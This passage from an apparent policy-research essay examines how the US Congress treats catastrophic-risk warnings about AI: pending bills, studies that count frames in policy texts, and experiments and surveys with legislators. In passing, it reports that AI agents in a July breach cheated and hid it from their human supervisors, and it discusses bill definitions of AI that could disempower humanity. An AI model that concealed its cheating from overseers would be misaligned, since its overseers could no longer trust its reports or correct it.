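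| Obernolte–Trahan bill | "Catastrophic risk" from the most advanced models | Public safety plans from large developers, oversight by the Commerce Department, a three-year override of state laws on AI development | Introduced in the House |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | Unsafe advanced models | Apparently a legal duty of care, power to block models and an override of state laws | Talks stalled by September 29 |
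| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence that people cannot control | Permanent ban, temporary pause on advanced AI, a new department | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2026 |
| Whitesides–Harrigan bill | AI systems that do AI research | Monitoring by a federal standards agency | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Power to block a model through a court, an override of some state laws | Circulated in Congress, leaked in October |

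### The superintelligence ban

Of these proposals, the Sanders–Casar bill offered the remedy that most closely matched the danger of extinction. Its sponsors released the details on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity," including by undermining the US government. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying either kind.

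A pause on other advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty," a term that usually means forced dissolution. The United States would also seek a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

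The definition is broader than the bill's name suggests. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the ban could also cover a system that only matched them across many tasks. The bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

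Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The objection is strong because the agents in the July breach tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors, and Sanders cited that breach as a reason for the bill. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected to repair some existing models instead of banning them. But a company could not be sure from the list of traits whether its model would be repaired or banned.

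Employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thought "an existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely result of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shared the fear of superintelligence and had supported the House kill switch bill, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

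### Testing, disclosure and the Senate talks

The bills with less drastic remedies all originated before September 2026. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, and a company that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). After the warnings, Hawley presented the bill as a modest step. He said the administration was already doing some testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

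Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in early June. It would require large developers to publish safety plans that include information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk." Obernolte had dismissed the idea of evil robots in 2023, but he was sponsoring one of the main bills on catastrophic risk even before the September warnings. A member can therefore reject the Terminator picture and still legislate against an AI disaster.

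Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other safety advocates and some Democrats disliked its three-year override of state laws. Trahan told the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a conference in Washington on September 15, that her bill should "just be the start." The conference also featured Sanders, a socialist senator, and Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist and former adviser to Trump. They agreed that the companies were dangerous, but such an alliance would find it harder to agree on the wording of a statute than to oppose one.

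Thune's talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, came closest to what Kingdon called the decision agenda. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes about how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether anyone would introduce a bill before the election.

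Coxon's warning can't have started this effort, because Thune and Klobuchar had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it may have spurred the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the government block unsafe models. That was a strong proposal for a Republican leader whose president opposed any new restriction.

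The draft would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding them if the federal standard was too weak. On September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, similarly urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In a letter to Senate leaders, posted online by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

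Talk of catastrophe may have made a compromise harder to reach. People who think that AI could end humanity have little reason to accept a weak law, particularly one that cancels stronger state laws. But Cantwell also objected to light rules and preemption on more ordinary grounds, and the talks faced obstacles unrelated to the advocates. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited other priorities and a lack of time. Several senators said that their party did not discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on September 15, three days after the company heads asked for a slowdown.

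In October, Cantwell released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported. Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

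The leak partly supports the Republicans' suspicion of self-interest, since relief from state laws would be worth a good deal to Anthropic. But Cruz had accused the companies of wanting the government in charge of everything, and this draft would have made it hard for the government to act. The draft looks more like an attempt to get a limited law than to shut out competitors.

### A narrower warning in June

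Three months before Coxon's post, heads of AI companies had sent Congress a much more specific warning, that AI was making it easier to design and create a biological weapon. They wanted a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their sales, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on June 5 in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Laboratories order custom-made DNA for ordinary research, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus.

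The letter was a complete frame because it named a danger, explained how AI contributed to it and asked for one measure that Congress could write into law. The cost would also fall mainly on DNA suppliers instead of the companies that signed. Even so, there is no sign that Congress had passed a screening requirement by early December 2026. A clear remedy may be easier to draft than a response to the risk of extinction, but this case gives no evidence that Congress acts on it faster.

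It also does not show that the narrow approach is worse. Congress often takes years to pass uncontroversial measures, and the letter reached a far smaller audience than Coxon did. The danger came up again in September, when Sanders and Casar announced their ban. They cited the use of AI to create new viruses and warned of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people. They were asking for a halt to advanced AI, while the executives had cited the same threat to ask for a check on DNA sales.

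### After the election

The midterms gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and the ban's supporters began preparing for another attempt. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, had backed similar proposals. Warnings from inside the industry also continued after the week of Coxon's resignation. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI that improved itself without limits. Christiano had expressed worry about the same process in September.

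On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency," but the speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one, that no vote followed the speech, and that the bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September.

Sanders spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children before he turned to extinction. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people, and that it could "threaten the very existence of humanity," according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He admitted that he was no expert and relied on people who were. He named Amodei, Musk, Wang and Christiano among them, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Sanders usually attacks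 technology executives as oligarchs, but here he relied on their warnings because he believed they were speaking against their own financial interest.

He also linked his fears to a run of outages in November that had disrupted banks, flights and email, and said they might be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns." This was the weakest part of his case, because the administration said the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Listeners who learned that an outage had an ordinary cause might trust the rest of the speech less.

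Sanders's main argument did not depend on the outages. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, then said he "would rather be safe than sorry." Even a small chance that AI would kill everyone could justify large sacrifices. Their size still matters, though, and Johnson objected that a pause might hand the lead to China, whose developers could then run into the same danger. Sanders's answer requires an international agreement, which senators can call for in a bill but can't secure by passing it.

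Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. He is also set to chair the Senate's health, education and labor committee, where he could hold hearings on AI. But the bill went to the Commerce Committee in September, and he will not chair that committee. Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, but most bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass.

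## Counting frames in policy documents, speeches and news

Remarks by Coxon, Hubinger and Kennedy drew enormous attention in September 2026, but they are weak evidence of how often people in Washington talk that way. Researchers can measure this by counting how many texts in a large collection use each frame. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, has produced the most detailed counts for American AI policy, but they stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

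### The federal government's own documents

For his 2023 study of federal strategy, Schiff started with 66 documents that the government had posted on AI.gov as its key AI texts. He dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. The other 63 came mostly from the White House and executive agencies, though a few were by the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for members of Congress. He labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs, from about 2,300 pages, by the problems, solutions, events and frames in them. The three frames were innovation (economic growth), geopolitics (rivalry with other countries) and ethics (social and moral effects).

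The size of innovation's lead over ethics depends on how frames are counted. Innovation appears at least once in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But when Schiff counted only the frame each document used most, innovation led in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four.

Ethics tended to appear more in introductions and mission statements than in proposals. When proposals did raise ethics, it was often to serve another goal. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology." Four solutions made up 53 percent of those proposed: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training workers. Schiff concludes that the government had added ethical concerns to economic and strategic priorities that stayed much the same.

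He offers two explanations from Kingdon's account of the policy stream. Officials believed engineers could fix some ethical problems, such as poor privacy protection, so proposals about those seemed workable. Broader demands, such as reducing inequality, clashed with what American policymakers would accept. A warning of extinction would have had trouble on both counts in those years, since it came with no agreed technical fix and implied restricting an industry the government wanted to promote.

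Schiff looked in the documents for the concerns that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had made famous and found them "hardly present." Nearly 96 percent of the events that the documents cited fell into a group he called traditional, which included technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry. The group also included experts' concerns, so the percentage does not measure how much alarm the documents expressed.

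Schiff did all the coding himself, so the results don't show whether another reader would have agreed with him. Agencies also write more cautiously than politicians talk. The lack of extinction warnings in their strategies is good evidence about the executive branch before 2021 but weak evidence about Congress.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied Congress more directly, using Twitter messages from 2017 through 2019. He wanted to know whether members take up AI, or a particular way of framing it, when the public does. He collected 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI and about 1.1 million messages by members of Congress, of which only 1,477 concerned AI. He also collected 5,773 *New York Times* articles mentioning AI.

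Schiff then built a list of keywords for each of three frames, this time calling the geopolitical one "competition." A message counted as using a frame if it contained at least one word from the list, so it could use several frames. "Privacy," "bias" and "harm" indicated ethics, for example, while "invest" and "growth" indicated innovation. To test the lists, he classified 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional messages by hand. Of the congressional messages that the list labeled as ethics, 98 percent were about ethics, and the list identified 87 percent of all the congressional messages about ethics. It identified only 70 percent of the public messages about ethics.

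Next he added up each week's messages to get a weekly series for each group and frame. The last step was to test whether one series helps predict another. One tool for this is vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own recent values and those of the others.

A small example shows how it works. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Week | Public messages using a frame (thousands) | Congressional messages using it |
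|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |

The congressional column from week 2 on follows a simple rule:

Congress this week = 2 + 0.5 × Congress last week + 0.4 × public last week

For week 3, that is 2 + 6 + 8 = 16. The public's burst in week 2 therefore produces four extra congressional messages in week 3, two in week 4 and one in week 5. Statisticians call this fading effect an impulse response. A researcher must estimate the multipliers from the counts alone. If the 0.4 is clearly different from zero, the public's past messages help predict Congress's, after allowing for Congress's own earlier counts. The researcher also tests whether Congress's past messages help predict the public's. Here Congress peaks in week 3 and the public does nothing unusual in week 4, so the public leads Congress.

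Real counts are much noisier, so the method needs many weeks of data, and Schiff had three years' worth. He included the *Times* as a third series and let each series depend on the previous two weeks. He also used simpler models to test whether Congress posted more in the same week that the public did. The table gives those results for a rise of one standard deviation in public messages, roughly a typical weekly swing. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were really none.

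| Subject of messages | Congress's weekly average | Extra congressional messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less effect on the public, about 2 percent for AI in general. The vector autoregression gave similar results, with public messages accounting for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but had no special influence on its attention to ethics. He notes that this may challenge common assumptions about what the public cares about or how policymakers respond to it.

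During these years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress members' AI messages to about half, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something other than the people tweeting with #AI probably prompted members to take up the subject. Those people were also not typical of the country, since Twitter's users were younger, more urban and better educated than most Americans.

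The evidence does not fully support the word "led". When Schiff used only the public's messages from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The main result is that the public and Congress tended to talk about AI in the same week. The impulse responses do not fully solve this problem, because calculating them the usual way requires assuming which side moved first within a week.

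Even a clear lag would not prove influence. Suppose that in week 2 of the invented example, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The public posted at once, and members waited a week while their staff checked the facts. The table would look the same even if no member had read any of the public's messages. Schiff's models do not include events like this, and he warns against reading the results as causal. To rule out such explanations, a researcher has to control who receives which message, as Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff did in an email experiment with state legislators.

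The finding on ethics is also uncertain, since the estimate is 13 percent but the true figure could be zero or as large as the estimate for innovation. The finding is weak evidence about catastrophe language, which Schiff did not measure separately. He notes that other researchers have used frames called "Killer Robots" and "Threat to Humanity," but none of his own word lists includes "extinction," "existential" or "Terminator." The ethics list does include "fear," "threat," "evil" and "humanity," so some warnings about the end of the world would have been counted together with complaints about privacy. A message telling people not to fear killer robots would also have been counted, because the method matches words and does not distinguish warnings from jokes or denials.

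### Counts of Congress since ChatGPT

Congress now pays more attention to AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts five witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37 percent in the current one. The jump in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with that year's extinction warnings, and the totals cannot separate the effects of the two or show what anyone said at the hearings.

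As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count, by party and year, of how often members of Congress use catastrophe language about AI in hearings, floor speeches and bills, though a few projects come close.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, which the pseudonymous writer zroe1 posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, comes closest to counting these frames in Congress. The writer used the AI model Claude to search the web for every member's statements on AI, and GPT-4o to score how much concern those statements showed about a risk to humanity. Most of the highest scorers were Democrats. But the 21 members the post lists as taking artificial general intelligence seriously were evenly split, with ten from each party and Bernie Sanders, an independent. By the writer's description, six of the ten Republicans were only or mainly concerned with winning a race against China,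 compared with one of the ten Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

The post calls the scores noisy, and the hearing transcripts support that. It describes Eric Burlison as concerned only with China, though in September 2025 he had asked a witness how anyone could give an AI values. The wider search does help with Don Beyer, whose 2024 remark about "deeper existential risks" was ambiguous. The post quotes him as saying, about the danger from advanced AI, that he did not want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously." The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. The scores also give only one value per member, so they cannot show change from year to year.

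The journalist Anusha Mathur sorted members of Congress by hand for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. She found enough material to classify 256 of them as critical of AI, positive or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party held the opposite view. These categories cover attitudes to AI in general, so a member can be classified as critical because of electricity bills without ever mentioning extinction.

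Mathur also asked members whether she had classified them correctly. Anxious Democratic press aides began to call, and about a dozen of their bosses moved from "critical" to "mixed." One was Dave Min, whom she had classified as critical because he said he feared "a revolution on our hands." A researcher with only the transcript would have left him as critical. It is unclear which label is right, because the quotation may have overstated Min's view or his office may have softened it.

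Others have read a few hearings closely. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It groups whole statements, usually about three lines long, into themes to examine the influence of industry. A close reader can recognize sarcasm, but the hearings all took place in one subcommittee while Democrats ran the Senate, so they cannot show how the parties differ or how Congress changed.

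Researchers have studied newspapers more. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. Counting frames by keyword can mislead when texts are long, as Schiff's figures for the *Times* show. By his keyword lists, 90 percent of its AI articles used the innovation frame, 69 percent used competition and 68 percent used ethics. A long article is likely to contain at least one word from each list, and a three-hour hearing would almost certainly do so.

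### What a sound count would need

A count of catastrophe language in Congress should therefore work with single speeches and answers instead of whole hearings. It should also measure mentions as a share of everything said, because witnesses at AI hearings increased sevenfold from 2022 to 2023, and mentions of extinction could have multiplied without their share changing. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, handles this well. It begins with about 1.5 million speeches, of which 19,411 (1.3 percent) appeared to concern AI and 5,317 concerned AI and work. For each party in each year, it estimates how often members raise AI and how often they connect it with work when they do. The same method could fill most of the gap for Congress if "work" were replaced with "extinction or loss of control".

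A count of frames in hearings would have to separate members' words from witnesses'. Scholars generally assume that the majority party invites witnesses who share its views, but *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) found this pattern in hearings on abortion and not in hearings on genetically modified food, where the witnesses did most of the arguing and members seemed to want information. AI hearings have often looked like the hearings on food. If they do work that way, counting the two groups together would attribute witnesses' fears to Congress.

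The hardest part of counting frames is determining what each speaker means. A search for "Terminator" would count John Delaney's reassurance in 2017 together with John Kennedy's alarm in 2026 and miss Blumenthal's warning of "human extinction." *RELATIO* (2021) improves on single-word searches by counting short statements of who does what. It tracked phrases such as "saddam hussein pose threat" over time in the Congressional Record after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The same technique could separate "AI threatens humanity" from "AI threatens jobs," but probably not a sincere sentence from a mocking one. To make that distinction, at least two people would have to independently label a sample as alarm, dismissal or quotation and report how often they agreed.

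Frames could be counted in congressional committee hearings using *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of those hearings, and in floor speeches using the Congressional Record. Bills would need a separate count because their language differs from their sponsors'. H.R. 9917 defines a "loss-of-control scenario", while Kennedy mentioned the Terminator in a speech. Even an accurate count could not show whether the language persuaded anyone.

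### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think catastrophe language changes the agenda for the worse. In 2023, after a series of extinction warnings from AI researchers and executives, several well-known researchers argued that the subject was distracting from harms AI was already causing. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, said that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate over what regulation should solve. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made a similar complaint, although Meta was one of the companies such critics wanted to regulate.

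Blake Richards and three other researchers proposed a mechanism for the argument in the magazine *Noema*. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Their own worry was that extinction by AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Baumgartner and Jones's work supports the premise about attention, since Congress as a whole can deal with only a few subjects at a time. But this limit does not determine which subjects lose attention. Extinction warnings might take time from the farm bill rather than from algorithmic bias. They might even help Congress address other AI problems, because an aide hired to understand superintelligence can also explain deepfakes.

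*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument about extinction talk into three supposed effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, and it leads companies to steer discussion toward the future. The paper replies that executives were already prominent because of their money and power, and that companies in most industries prefer to regulate themselves. It adds that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulation now. The first reply is convincing about why executives have influence, but they could still use extinction talk to direct that influence. Altman's answers to the Senate in May 2023 fit the critics' account poorly, since he asked for licensing and avoided the word "extinction."

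In late 2023 a researcher who works on AI governance used aggregate data to test the claim that talk of extinction was crowding out attention to AI's present harms. Interest in those harms had mostly not fallen after the extinction warnings that spring. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher than before, and prominent critics of present-day AI were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million that August, its largest grant to the group so far, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

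The same researcher also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation increase in searches for existential risk, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount.

This is weak evidence, as the researcher admitted. ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic, so interest in bias could have grown and still have been lower than it would have been without the extinction warnings. The statistical model assumes that nothing outside it affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news. The term "copyright" covers much more than AI. Foundations may take months to decide on a grant, and the data ended only about half a year after the warnings.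 The researcher also disclosed being closer to the people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested the claim with experiments on individuals, which avoid the ChatGPT problem but do not measure how legislators use their time.

The most relevant measure for Congress is what it passed. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. According to NOTUS, one vote on it was 409 to 2. Congress acted on this present harm despite two years of warnings about extinction from AI. Those warnings may still have kept other bills from getting a hearing, but no one has counted such cases.

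## Experiments and surveys with legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether a story could win legislators' attention as well as expert information could, even on a subject as technical as AI. Daniel Schiff and his Purdue colleague Kaylyn Jackson Schiff wrote messages to state legislators and randomly assigned which message each legislator received.

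### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021 the two researchers and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar that December. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one emphasizing economic and technological competition and the other emphasizing social and ethical effects. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

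The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, signed up for the webinar, or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterward.

Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control group, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff gave the increase for stories as 30 percent, apparently rounding down. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one in both parties, although innovation had dominated the federal documents that Schiff coded.

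These percentages are relative to the control group's rate, which neither the paper's abstract nor the article gives. Without that rate, readers can't work out how many more offices responded. The table multiplies invented control rates by 1.28 and 1.34 to show how much the answer depends on the control rate.

| Hypothetical control rate | Rate with expert information | Rate with a story | Extra offices per 1,000 sent a story |
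|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |
| 20% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 68 |

In every row, the story does only slightly better than the expert information. At a control rate of 10 percent, the difference is six offices per 1,000. If the offices were split evenly, each group had about 2,400, and chance alone would often produce a gap that small between groups of that size. The experiment therefore supports the paper's conclusion that stories work about as well as expertise, but it doesn't show that they work better.

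Legislatures with long sessions and plenty of staff engaged more with the emails than those that meet for perhaps a month a year. This is a problem for advocates, because the legislatures with the least information were harder to reach. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI also engaged more. Congress has plenty of staff but is no longer new to AI, so the first finding suggests it would engage more and the second suggests it would engage less. Both findings are only associations, because the researchers could randomize the emails but not the states.

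The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of catastrophe language, because neither of those stories was about extinction. Williams's arrest had already happened, and a legislator could easily imagine it happening to a constituent, whereas a story about the end of humanity depends on a disputed prediction. Such a story might get more clicks because it is alarming, or fewer because it sounds like a movie. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, when few offices were hearing much about AI.

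Clicking a link takes even less commitment than making a remark in a hearing, and far less than sponsoring a bill. An aide may click out of curiosity or to learn what the other side is arguing. Some of the increase may also have come from the links themselves, since a story or fact sheet is more inviting than a think tank's website.

A message can even get attention without winning support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that the advocates' messages they tested on state legislators could undermine support for early childcare policies. The messenger matters too. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two state legislatures from 2016 to 2018 that measured the positions legislators took, not their clicks. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced them more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. If Congress is similar, the same warning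 about AI may influence members more when it comes from a committee's own staff than from a campaigner.

### What turns AI into a party issue

The Schiffs followed up the experiment with an online survey, working with Robin Jacobson of the University of Puget Sound. Their paper, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, about 2 percent of those contacted, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. The sample resembled the country's legislators in most respects, but 65 percent of it was Republican, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. People who answer a survey about AI are probably also more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

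Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the problem. Overall, 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given a choice between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight or industry self-regulation. They were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving the government more capacity and expertise in AI.

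Jacobson and colleagues propose four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a partisan dispute: how people define the problem, which remedy they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They developed the idea through case studies of laws in three states.

| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secrecy of software that assesses defendants before trial | Opened records about the software to the public | Unanimous |
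| Illinois, 2019 | Job applicants' privacy | Required notice and consent before AI reviews a video interview | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A few Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance pricing | Required insurers to test their systems and report on them | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several risks of facial recognition | Paused purchases by police and schools and set interim rules | Republicans split |

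The Idaho bill shows how a sponsor can avoid a trigger. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents replied that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then shifted his argument to transparency, saying, "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box." The legislature dropped the bias requirement and passed the rest. Chaney also asked what life would be like in 2054, possibly alluding to *Minority Report*, a film set that year in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

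A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill. The software threatened their business because it could lead courts to release more defendants without bail. Industry can therefore push Republicans toward or away from regulation, depending on whose business AI disrupts.

In Colorado, insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed the 2021 bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two industry witnesses opposed it. This second bill was tougher but won more Republican votes. The authors credit the academics, the weak opposition and the decision to cover schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. There are too few cases to tell which of these mattered most. The authors also studied only bills that became law,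 so they could not observe a trigger that caused a bill to fail.

Jacobson and colleagues do not discuss extinction warnings. They come closest when they argue that the parties could cooperate while AI's dangers remained a "broad sense of unknown consequences," and predict that cooperation would become harder as those dangers came to feel more concrete. In the survey, 65 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans also thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so their figure could easily be off by 15 points, but the gap between the parties is larger. The cases end in 2022, so they cannot explain the dispute within the Republican Party in September 2026.

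### Local officials and congressional aides

A larger survey of county, city and township officials also found that they shared worries about AI but disagreed about remedies. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

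The officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022 they were almost evenly divided on whether AI's overall effect through 2100 would be good or bad, but by 2023, 55 percent expected it to be bad and 22 percent expected it to be good. As with the jump in hearing witnesses in 2023, the change could reflect ChatGPT, that spring's extinction warnings or both. For the years to 2050, majorities expected the familiar problems of surveillance, misinformation and political polarization to grow.

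Of the local officials, 52 percent said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. That may be one reason the Schiffs' emails worked, since a legislator who knows little about a subject has a reason to open a fact sheet.

Senior congressional aides have repeatedly reported concern about AI but doubted that Congress would act. In a 2023 edition of Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63 percent said the member they worked for thought it was important for that Congress to prioritize laws on AI's potential risks. Only 13 percent thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year.

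Three years later, aides were no more hopeful. In April 2026, 11 percent expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of the current Congress, compared with 48 percent for the farm bill and 43 percent for protections for children online, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Among Republicans, 18 percent expected the AI framework to pass, compared with 5 percent among Democrats. Aides had been somewhat more optimistic about a narrower measure in late 2025, when 25 percent thought Congress would probably override state AI rules in 2026, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025).

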